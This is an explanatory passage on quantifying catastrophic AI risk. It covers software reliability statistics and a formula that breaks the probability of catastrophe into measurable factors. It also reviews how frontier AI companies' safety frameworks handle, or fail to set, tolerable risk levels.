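Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli with a different argument. If we know only that a system has run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. Four years without a catastrophe would then support no more than an even chance of another four. Stronger confidence requires other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognizes that such low failure rates are difficult to demonstrate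 by testing.

The formula for AI catastrophes is one attempt to supply other evidence. It breaks a probability that nobody can measure into parts, some of which a developer can measure. Engineers do this successfully with mechanical and electronic components, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that it works less well for design faults, because the engineer often derives the model from the design and so leaves out whatever the designer overlooked. The formula has the same weakness, since it includes only the routes to catastrophe that its author thought of.

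### Tolerable risk in AI safety frameworks

AI companies had not adopted comparable targets by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the documents in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risk. None of the companies expressed how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability.

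Some developers gave a figure for severity only. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and explicitly attached no risk acceptance criteria to them. Any of these figures could define the last stage of the formula, but the backward calculation can't begin without a tolerable probability.

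Most companies set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) describes the alternative of limiting the risk itself. For example, a company might state that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. According to the paper, such limits are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use.

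People disagree about how much precision to demand. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) argues that AI companies' frameworks fall short of even basic risk management in mature industries, although many claim to address global catastrophes. It adds that nuclear plant operators must understand their plants well enough, and have robust enough backups, to often recover even from several unprecedented failures. On this view, a risk estimate would mean little without a similar understanding of the models.

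*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects probability estimates for human extinction from AI, because no past events are similar enough to base them on. It argues that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. This is a strong objection to any estimate of the formula's last factor, but a much weaker one to estimates of the earlier factors, which developers can measure in ordinary use.

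A company could therefore set numerical limits on the earlier factors without estimating the chance of catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. They found no framework with a measurable limit like this for its misuse safeguards. Such a limit would be easy to check, but the company still couldn't say how much catastrophic risk remained.
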